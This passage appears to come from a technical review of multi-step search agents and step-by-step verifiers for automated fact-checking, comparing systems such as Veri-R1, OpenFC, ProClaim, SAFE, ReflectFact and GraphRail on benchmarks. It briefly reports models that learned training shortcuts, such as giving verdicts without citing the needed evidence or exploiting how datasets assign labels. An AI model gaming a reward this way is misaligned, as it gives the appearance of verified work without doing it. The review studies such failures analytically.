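He and colleagues trained the models on FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, a dataset of multi-step claims, and tested them on five datasets. Joint accuracy counts a claim only if both the verdict and the cited evidence are correct. Each cell gives joint accuracy and then ordinary accuracy, in per cent:

| Model | FEVEROUS | EX-FEVER | FEVER | SciFact | HoVer |
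|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 17 / 50 | 18 / 43 | 19 / 63 | 23 / 54 | 46 / 62 |
| Qwen 3B, trained with evidence supplied | 19 / 53 | 18 / 50 | 30 / 67 | 28 / 65 | 46 / 62 |
| Qwen 3B, trained while searching | 29 / 61 | 32 / 61 | 49 / 70 | 39 / 63 | 54 / 64 |
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 14 / 54 | 15 / 46 | 26 / 66 | 24 / 66 | 54 / 66 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 27 / 65 | 25 / 55 | 41 / 74 | 38 / 75 | 59 / 74 |

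The evidence score (the average of E) also rose. For Qwen 3B, it went from 0.27 to 0.48 on FEVEROUS and from 0.23 to 0.46 on FEVER. The trained model had higher joint accuracy than GPT-4o on four of the five datasets, but GPT-4o gave the correct verdict more often on four of the five.

Much of the gain seems to come from better citation. On FEVER, Qwen's joint accuracy rose by 30 points, but the share of claims for which it gave the right verdict and cited all the gold passages, even if it also cited others, rose by only nine points. The model had mainly learned to leave out passages it didn't need. On SciFact, more than half of the gain came from NEI claims, where joint accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. Joint accuracy after training was still only 11% on supported claims and 15% on refuted ones.

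The comparisons do suggest that practice with searching matters. Training with the same reward but with the evidence supplied helped less, and fine-tuning on GPT-4o's written reasoning barely helped. Without the evidence reward, Qwen's evidence score improved for about 40 training steps and then declined. Without the validity weight, both models did worse, and after about 60 steps Qwen increasingly gave verdicts without citing all the gold passages, which He and colleagues interpret as a learned shortcut.

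The choice of test claims favoured iterative search, because the team kept only those that GPT-4o judged perfectly when given the evidence. The needed passages therefore existed, and a model could use them once it found them.

### Search agents on the open web

In September 2026, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, tested search agents on the live web, where neither condition is guaranteed. They trained Qwen3-8B to search, open pages and decide when to stop. They compared the resulting agent, OpenFC, with other open models and with GPT-5.4, a frontier model from OpenAI. QuanTemp++ contains numerical claims, ClaimPlus recent claims and HealthFC health claims. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

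| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | QuanTemp++ | ClaimPlus | ClimateFEVER | HealthFC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no search | 53 | 79 | 44 | 51 | 49 | 61 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4, web search | 77 | 79 | 65 | 67 | 46 | 56 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 48 | 53 | 36 | 34 | 44 | 41 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B, with search | 58 | 69 | 50 | 55 | 42 | 30 | 51 |
| MiroThink 30B, with search | 73 | 71 | 71 | 58 | 48 | 43 | 60 |
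| OpenFC | 75 | 90 | 87 | 66 | 47 | 57 | 70 |

Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 24 points on AVeriTeC and 16 on ClaimPlus, made no difference on SciFact, and lowered accuracy on climate and health claims. These figures compare search with no search, so they don't measure the effect of a second or third search. The AVeriTeC gain may also include leakage. The team blocked fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim for agents that used the team's search tools, but GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's own search.

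OpenFC's lead over GPT-5.4 comes from the three datasets that supplied its training claims. On the other three (ClaimPlus, ClimateFEVER and HealthFC), OpenFC averages 56.7% and GPT-5.4 averages 56.1%. That is still a strong result for OpenFC, which has only 8 billion parameters.

The training reward discourages the agent from stopping too early. A correct verdict earns 1 point, and an efficient search can add up to 0.15, but only if the agent makes more than three tool calls. The bonus is largest for the shortest correct attempt with more than three calls, and it halves for every two calls beyond that. If the shortest such attempt took five calls, an attempt with seven gets half the bonus and one with nine gets a quarter.

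Reinforcement learning reduced OpenFC's exact repeats of queries and page visits from 8.3% to 0.2% on QuanTemp++. OpenFC averaged 9.1 calls per claim, compared with 9.9 before this training and 17.5 for MiroThink, so longer searches don't explain its accuracy. Giving more weight to claims with rarer verdicts, with no other change to ordinary reinforcement learning, raised accuracy on QuanTemp++ from 74% to 86%, while the number of calls fell. The agent may partly have learned how that dataset assigns its labels.

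### Reusing evidence across claims

A system that checks many claims about the same subject may search for the same facts each time. *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory that carries evidence from one claim to the next. A model lists the people, things and relationships in the claim. The program uses their names to look up stored evidence and gives it to the model before the search loop begins. After the verdict, the program saves useful new passages under the same names.

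With GPT-5-mini and a limit of five steps per claim, memory cut the total number of tool calls on five datasets from 1,840 to 948:

| Dataset | Tool calls without → with memory | Macro-F1 without → with memory |
|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 234 → 110 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| BingCheck | 159 → 38 | 0.77 → 0.80 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 757 → 331 | 0.76 → 0.79 |
| HoVer | 348 → 216 | 0.61 → 0.63 |
| SciFact | 342 → 253 | 0.63 → 0.69 |

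Memory saved least on HoVer and SciFact, probably because the sampled claims had fewer subjects in common.

MERMAID's advantage over FIRE was smaller. With GPT-4o, it scored 0.80 against 0.77 on FacTool-QA, and 0.77 against 0.76 on both BingCheck and Factcheck-Bench. When Cao and colleagues reviewed 166 cases where GPT-5-mini disagreed with the dataset's label, they agreed with the model in at least half. The labels are therefore too noisy for a difference of 0.01 to mean much.

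Some models did better when they could not search. Llama models often called the same tools repeatedly, which filled their context and led to wrong verdicts even after they had found the right evidence. Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 on Factcheck-Bench rose from 0.54 to 0.65 when its tools were switched off and it was given evidence that GPT-5-mini had collected.

Memory can also spread errors from one claim to another. If the system saves a false passage about Acme, that passage can reach the judge for every later claim about the company. MERMAID stores the date of each retrieval, which could help identify outdated evidence but not false evidence.

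### Claims about scientific consensus

The October 2026 study *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* used 718 claims whose evidence is scattered across research papers. The claims come from five expert databases on molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy. The team removed many claims that a model could judge from memory.

ProClaim searches recursively, meaning that its agent uses what it has learned so far to choose the next search. The agent keeps its notes in a file outside the model's context. Each note contains a fact, its source and whether it supports the claim. A separate judge scores the notes from 0 to 1, and the search stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds.

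All the systems below used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its extended reasoning switched off. Accuracy and input tokens are averages over all the claims, some of them worked out from the results for each database:

| System | Accuracy | Input tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 37% | 200 |
| One search, five abstracts | 47% | 2,000 |
| FIRE | 55% | 4,500 |
| ReAct, a plain search loop | 64% | 128,000 |
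| PaperQA2, a literature agent | 66% | 255,000 |
| Codex, a general agent | 68% | 276,000 |
| Claude Code, a general agent | 68% | 279,000 |
| ProClaim | 73% | 739,000 |

Here, searching repeatedly clearly beat searching once. ProClaim's lead over Claude Code and Codex is statistically significant, but it read more than twice as much text as they did, even without counting what the smaller model read to extract the facts. Much of the text was repeated, and Anthropic charges less for repeated text. ProClaim also did worse than both general agents on two of the three biology databases. Much of its overall lead comes from the nuclear claims, where it got 52% right and they got about 20%, mostly because they abstained.

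FIRE did worst on the nuclear claims, where evidence was sparse, getting only 8% right and abstaining on 12%. Since 77 of the 85 claims are true, most of its errors were probably refutations of true claims. In this study, a fruitless search counts as grounds for "refute", so a search that stops too soon can easily produce a false refutation.

The team then tested ProClaim's parts on 200 claims. With the same retrieved papers, Sonnet 4.6 judged 77% of them correctly from the extracted facts, 70% from full texts and 65% from abstracts. The full loop also scored 77%, so the model did just as well reading the final notes once. A ReAct agent with the same fact extraction but no file of notes scored 63%.

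The results for stopping rules are less encouraging:

| Who or what decides when to stop | Accuracy | Average calls to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained judge | 77% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 2.3 |
| Random signal | 70% | 2.9 |
| Signal that always says "continue" | 69% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68% | 2.4 |
| Instruction to use all four rounds | 65% | 3.1 |

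The study concludes that a trained judge works better than a fixed number of search rounds, and the difference is statistically significant. But a random signal also beat the fixed rounds and scored about as high as the 9-billion-parameter judge. A bad stopping rule may therefore be no better than chance, and the fixed-round instruction may be an unusually weak baseline. The trained judge also learned to treat evidence as sufficient when the papers agree, so it may keep searching when a question is genuinely disputed.

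### Why the record is mixed

Suppose 30 of 100 verdicts are wrong because the packet is incomplete. To repair one of them, the model must notice the gap, the missing evidence must exist in the collection, the new search must find it, and the judge must use it correctly. If each step has a 70% chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of a repair is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the loop would correct about seven verdicts. If the extra passages made four correct verdicts wrong, the net gain would be three percentage points, which a test with 100 claims could easily miss.

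Each condition failed in at least one experiment. On AVeriTeC, the FIRE-style agent of Usmanova and colleagues asked for a second search on some claims, but these numbered fewer than half of those judged wrongly after a single search. The full stores used by Pavlíček and colleagues lacked much of the AVeriTeC evidence, and on Wikipedia their controllers seldom found what the first search had missed. The Llama models in MERMAID found the right evidence but judged it wrongly.

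| System | Could a search find the evidence? | Model | Search limit | Did the baseline get equal computation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | Usually, and the model often knew the answer | GPT-4o | A cap, rarely needed | No, it used more | Similar accuracy to SAFE, lower cost |
| Veri-R1 | Yes, in a fixed collection | 3B models | 3 searches | Same limit, no training | Joint accuracy up 6 to 30 points |
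| MERMAID's memory | Often, and claims shared subjects | GPT-5-mini | 5 steps | Same limit, more calls used | Macro-F1 up 0.02 to 0.06 |
| OpenFC | It varied | Qwen3-8B | 30 calls | Same limit, no training | Accuracy up 20 points over untrained Qwen with search |
| ProClaim | With difficulty | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 rounds | No, it used less | 5 points above general agents |
| Controllers of Pavlíček and colleagues, full stores | On Wikipedia yes, on AVeriTeC only partly | Qwen 3.5 9B | 3 to 6 searches | No, it used less | No clear gain |

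More searching has the best chance of helping when the evidence exists but a single query can't retrieve it. If the first search or the model's memory already settles the claim, the extra passages are mostly noise. If the evidence isn't in the collection, the system can only abstain. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study by Tian and colleagues that fits this pattern: a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER. They also cite McCleary and Ghawaly, who found that question-answering accuracy rose with more searches up to about three, then levelled off.

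Model size matters, but training can make up for some of the difference. Without such training, Qwen3-8B made too few tool calls on the open web, only 2.3 per claim, while the Llama models made too many. Veri-R1 and OpenFC improved small models a great deal, though part of the gain came from teaching them to cite passages or assign labels.

The search loop uses more passages and model calls than the methods it is compared with. These could raise accuracy by themselves, so the remaining gains are harder to attribute to the loop. A fairer baseline would use the same number of tokens on one large retrieval, or on several independent verdicts from the same set of evidence. None of the comparisons in the table includes such a baseline.

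## Does checking each step stop errors from spreading?

More searching doesn't help if the model misreads what it finds. Suppose a system has the passage that places Alder in France, but writes down that Alder is in Belgium. Every later step then starts from the wrong country. Designers have tried to catch such mistakes at different points:

| Method | What it can catch in the Acme example | What it can miss |
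|---|---|---|
| Check the final verdict | "Supported", when no passage places Alder in France | A correct verdict that rests on a false step |
| Check each step before the next one | "Alder is in Belgium", as soon as the model writes it | A false passage that the step reports accurately |
| Have models argue before the verdict | A passage about Alder that one model overlooked | A fact that no passage contains |

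CoVer's support check belongs in the first row. A test that looks only at the final answer can miss many errors in the reasoning. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) examined answers by Search-R1, a 2025 model trained to search while it reasons, taking 500 from each of three sets of multi-step questions. Among the correct answers, the reasoning contained an error in 20% of cases on HotpotQA, 44% on Musique and 55% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

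### The SAFE step verifier

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) describes a checker that works during the reasoning. It is unrelated to Google's older SAFE, one of the systems compared with FIRE. A generator model proposes one step at a time, and each step must express one triple, meaning two entities and the relation between them, such as (Mira, born in, Alder). Because a triple holds only one fact, the checker rarely has to deal with a step that is partly right.

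A second model, the verifier, compares the step with the passages and the earlier steps. If it finds an error, it returns the type of error, an explanation and an instruction for fixing it, and the generator can retry up to three times. There are four categories of error, illustrated here with the question of which country Acme's founder was born in:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Procedural | The model repeats that Mira founded Acme, or looks up Acme's shops. |
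| Attribution | The model states that Alder is in France before any passage has given the country. |
| Logical | The model infers that Mira was born in France because Mira lives there. |
| Final answer | The steps are sound, but the model answers "Alder" when the question asks for a country. |

To build training data, the team had gpt-oss-120b turn each question's gold passages into triples and look for an unbroken path to the answer. They discarded the 3% to 14% of questions in each dataset that had no such path. They made valid chains of steps from the rest, then had gpt-oss-120b insert errors into them and write the matching feedback. They also added examples of mistakes that an early version of the verifier kept making. The final verifier is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 11,500 examples.

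The team tested it with five generators of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each dataset. The ten passages for each question included all the necessary ones. These are the average accuracies:

| Questions | No checking | Generator checks itself | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 80.8% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| HotpotQA | 85.5% | 83.7% | 90.3% |
| Musique | 63.9% | 63.3% | 75.6% |
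| Average | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |

The paper reports an average gain of 8.8 points over no checking. The average gain is 7.3 points if each generator is compared with the better of its two baselines, no checking and self-checking. The difference comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which did better with self-checking than with no checking, although self-checking made Llama worse in other tests in the paper.

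It is less clear how much of the gain comes from catching errors. With SAFE, the five generators' accuracy rose from between 67% and 81% to between 84% and 86%, which suggests that much of the reasoning came from the verifier. The verifier's instructions can contain the correct fact. When a generator's output confused Lake Eden with a town in New York, the instruction was to state that the lake is in Alberta, Canada. Accuracy fell by 2 to 7.5 points for the three generators that were tested with the verifier's explanations but not its instructions.

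The verifier had also been trained on questions from these three datasets, but the generators had not. A fairer comparison would train a generator on the same examples and test it without the verifier.

Stronger generators gained less. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%, but each was tested on 300 questions, so the gains are only nine and ten questions.

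Of the errors the verifier detected, 59% came in the first three steps, where they could have affected everything after them. However, 64% of all detected errors were procedural, such as repeating a known fact, which wastes a step but doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

SAFE needed fewer than 15 model calls per question on average. These calls processed about 48,000 tokens per question, though prompt caching could avoid recomputing 89% of them.

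### Removing a necessary passage

In another test, Kwon and colleagues removed one gold passage from each question. They added "missing evidence" to the verifier's error categories and trained it to write a search query for what was missing. BM25 then fetched three passages from the full collection.

For the Acme claim, the verifier could ask which country Alder is in once a step had established that Mira was born there.

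Accuracy rose from 44.9% without the search to 85.8% with it, averaged over three generators and 100 questions per dataset. The same generators scored about as high in the main test with every passage present, so the search recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

Kwon and colleagues did not test a search that used the original question, so the 40.9 points measure the value of searching again, not of the verifier's query. Every question was also missing a passage that the collection contained. The test therefore doesn't show how often the verifier would ask for evidence it already had, or what it would do if the evidence did not exist, and a fact-checker would face both problems.

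### ReflectFact checks claims

SAFE answers questions, whereas Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectFact*, apply step checking to claims. Their system uses GPT-4o-mini for every stage:

1. Find an indirect description in the claim, such as "the band that recorded 'Make Them Gold'", and use the evidence to identify what it refers to.
2. Replace the description with the name.
3. Split the rewritten claim into questions and answer each one from the evidence.
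4. Combine the answers into a verdict.

The replacement step can remove the detail that makes a claim false. In the paper's example, the claim mentions "a 2017 American black comedy crime film", and a system replaces those words with *War Dogs*. The film came out in 2016, but the rewritten claim no longer contains a year to check.

ReflectFact's reflection check is meant to catch this. After a step such as the replacement, the model receives the step's input and output, with a reminder that they are part of a fact-check and that it must report any inconsistency. If it finds one, it redoes the step.

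A separate check is meant to catch answers that came from the model's memory instead of the evidence. The model answers the same question again without the evidence. If the two answers agree, the first may have come from memory, so the model has to answer once more and quote the text that supports its answer. This will also flag many sound answers, because memory and evidence often agree when both are right.

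The tests used 4,000 claims from HoVer and 4,071 from EX-FEVER. The figures are macro-F1, by the number of linked facts in the claim:

| Version | HoVer: 2 / 3 / 4 facts | EX-FEVER: 2 / 3 facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct verdict | 76.7 / 73.1 / 68.9 | 80.1 / 72.1 |
| ReflectFact without reflection | 80.7 / 73.8 / 70.0 | 84.0 / 76.7 |
| ReflectFact without the memory check | 82.7 / 76.0 / 72.6 | 84.2 / 77.8 |
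| ReflectFact | 83.3 / 76.9 / 73.7 | 86.7 / 80.6 |

Overall, ReflectFact scored 78.5 on HoVer and 83.8 on EX-FEVER, about three points above the best competing system on each. Reflection added 2.6 to 3.9 points, with larger gains on claims with more linked facts, as expected if it stops errors from spreading. The memory check added about a point on HoVer and 2.6 on EX-FEVER.

GPT-4o-mini is checking its own work here, and self-checking usually made the generators in the SAFE experiments perform worse. The results may differ because GPT-4o-mini only compares a sentence before and after a replacement, which is easier than judging a whole line of reasoning. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

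These results also come from favourable conditions. Zhao and colleagues supplied the gold evidence and removed the NEI claims, so they did not test the checks with passages missing. In a sample of 40 remaining errors, they classed 33 as factual hallucinations, so many false statements still got past both checks.

The paper gives no figures for cost or time. Judging by its description, a claim with one indirect reference and two questions needs at least 13 model calls: seven for the basic stages, three for answers without evidence and three for reflection. Corrections would require more calls.

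### What the model knew at each step

A step that is unsupported when the model writes it can look sound later if a search happens to confirm the guess. GraphRail, a system Jeon and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids crediting such guesses by checking each step only against the evidence available when the model wrote it.

GraphRail turns the question, the passages and the reasoning into triples. A language model extracts them, and a program then compares the three sets by similarity of meaning. For each fact the question requires, the program assigns one of six states. For the country Alder is in, they would be:

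| State | Passages so far | Current reasoning | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Don't give the country | Doesn't address it | Search |
| Open | Don't give the country | Asks for it | Search |
| Unused | France | Doesn't address it | Use the passage |
| Unsupported | Don't give the country | France | Reconsider the statement |
| Conflict | Belgium | France | Reconsider the statement |
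| Grounded | France | France | Continue |

The program doesn't need to know the correct answer to tell these states apart.

The team first used GraphRail to audit finished reasoning, and counted an alarm as correct if human annotators had also found an error. On Search-R1's HotpotQA answers, the version with a 4-billion-parameter extractor caught 96% of the faulty cases, while GPT-4.1-mini, used as an ordinary judge, caught 56%.

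However, only 58% of GraphRail's alarms were correct, compared with 83% for GPT-4.1-mini. About 55% of the cases contained an error, so these figures imply that GraphRail flagged roughly 84% of the error-free cases and GPT-4.1-mini about 14%.

This problem is hard to see in the paper's preferred score, F6, a version of F1 that gives far more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms. GraphRail scored 94.3, but a program that flagged every case would have scored about 98.

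Jeon and colleagues also sent GraphRail's diagnoses to three search agents while they worked. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers without and with this feedback, again using the 4-billion-parameter extractor:

| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 56.6 → 57.4 | 38.8 → 45.8 | 11.2 → 14.6 |
| ReSearch | 56.4 → 59.6 | 49.4 → 53.6 | 19.4 → 17.6 |
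| ReAct | 42.0 → 39.0 | 42.8 → 39.8 | 7.6 → 10.0 |

The feedback helped Search-R1 on every dataset but made ReAct worse on two of the three. Jeon and colleagues blame ReAct's rigid format, in which the feedback gets mixed up with the retrieved text. False alarms could be another reason, especially on HotpotQA, where more of the reasoning was sound to begin with.

An audit took about 1.2 seconds per answer with the smallest extractor and 4.1 to 4.6 seconds with the largest. GPT-4.1-mini took 2 to 3 seconds.

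### Arguing before the verdict

Models can also challenge each other's reading of the evidence. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DebateCV, in which one model argues for the claim and another argues against it, using the same passages. A moderator decides after each round whether to continue, and gives the verdict when the debate ends.

One claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett as a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. Some passages gave 27 October, the day she took up the post, and a model working alone returned "conflicting evidence". In the debate, the two sides argued about what "confirmed" meant, and the moderator correctly chose "supported".

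The team tested the system on 500 AVeriTeC claims. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, and the table names the model that gave the verdict:

| Method | Gold evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single judge | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o, cooperating agents | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o, moderating a debate | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained single judge | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
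| Llama 3.1 8B, trained moderator | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |

Debate beat a single untrained judge by a wide margin but beat cooperation by only two or three claims out of 500, so opposing roles seem to matter less than having several model calls. Training mattered more than either. It raised the Llama moderator's score from 53.4% to 72.0% with retrieved evidence, while debate added 1.8 points to a trained single judge's score.

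Some of the training gain probably comes from what the moderator learned about AVeriTeC's labels, since it labeled 65.0% of claims correctly with no evidence. Before training, the Llama moderator wrongly returned "conflicting evidence" for 26.2% of the claims that had a different label, compared with 12.6% for a single Llama judge. Training reduced the moderator's rate to 1.5%.

A debate cost $0.0211 per claim, compared with $0.0062 for a single judge. The debate used about seven times as many tokens, but the difference in cost was smaller because the debaters used a cheaper model.

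### When the checker reads the same evidence

Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, measured how much a checker misses when it reads the same false passage as the model. They changed one figure in the passage and had Mistral-7B answer 60 questions about company filings. Checking against the altered passage caught 35% of the wrong answers, while checking against the original caught 77%. With DeepSeek-R1-8B and 40 questions, the rates were 68% and 90%.

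Asking Mistral five times didn't reveal the problem. Its answers agreed with one another about as often after the change as before (59% and 55%), but the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to zero.

The 77% is an upper limit, because a real system would first have to find a correct source. Even checking against a correct source misses some errors, since a wrong answer can be a number that appears in the source but refers to something else. When the passages were unaltered, half of Mistral's answers were wrong, and neither check reduced the share of errors that went unnoticed.

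Using a different model as the checker doesn't guarantee independence either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure called a Tribunal on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Two model roles propose quoted findings, and a program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without being told whether the proposer offered it as support or refutation. The program derives a verdict from the accepted findings, or abstains if there are none.

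Every method read the same packets, which contained the gold evidence and some unrelated passages:

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One reading by a 9-billion-parameter judge | 186 |
| Majority of five readings by that judge | 196 |
| Tribunal alone | 153 to 164 |
| Judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

The Tribunal alone did worse than a single reading because it abstained on almost half of the claims. When used as a second opinion, it added nine correct verdicts, but five plain readings added ten at a similar cost. Replacing the auditor with a larger model, or one from a different family, did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more accurate or more independent of the judge. When the team withheld the gold evidence, the judges and the Tribunal still reached decisive verdicts on 7% to 14% of claims.

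### From detection to net gain

Whether a check improves accuracy depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose the system retries every answer the checker flags and keeps the new one. The change in the number of correct answers is then

net gain = N × [w × d × r − (1 − w) × f × b]

Here N is the number of answers and w is the share that are wrong. The checker flags a share d of the wrong answers (the detection rate), and the retry corrects a share r of those flagged (the repair rate). The checker also flags a share f of the correct answers (the false-alarm rate), and the retry makes a share b of those wrong. Hegde (2026) gives an equivalent formula in *Detection Is Not Enough*.

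Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong. If the checker flags 60% of the wrong answers (d) and a retry corrects 50% of those (r), it flags 18 and the retry corrects nine. If the checker also flags 10% of the 70 correct answers (f) and the retry spoils 30% of those (b), it flags seven and the retry spoils about two. The net gain is about seven correct answers.

The table changes the false-alarm rate and keeps the other three rates fixed. The last column applies the check to every step of a five-step chain in which each step has a 90% chance of being right before checking:

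| False-alarm rate | Net gain, 30 of 100 wrong | Net gain, 10 of 100 wrong | Chance that all five steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 0 | 59% |
| 2% | +8.6 | +2.5 | 68% |
| 10% | +6.9 | +0.3 | 60% |
| 20% | +4.8 | −2.4 | 52% |
| 50% | −1.5 | −10.5 | 32% |

A checker helps a more accurate system less, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers it could wrongly change. When every step is checked, the checker can fix an error or introduce one at each step. In this example, a checker that wrongly flags a fifth of the correct steps makes the chain do worse than it would with no checker.

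The detection and repair rates in the example are close to recent measurements from software work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected. When they signaled an error, they were right 93% of the time. But software agents can run a program to see whether it works, while a fact-checker has no equivalent test for most claims.

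In Hegde's experiment, detecting errors accurately helped little because retrying rarely fixed them. The experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retrying corrected only 58 of these and made 50 of the 67 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of eight. Similarly, in fact-checking, seven of ten judges lost more correct verdicts than they gained under the validation rules that Pavlíček and colleagues tested.

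Models correct errors much better when the checker supplies the missing fact. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the checker gave the model a reference value each time it flagged an error, and the model corrected 80% to 97% of the flagged errors. The checker was worse at detecting errors. It caught only 19% of those involving one property, the energy needed to form a material, even after the team added a component to find them.
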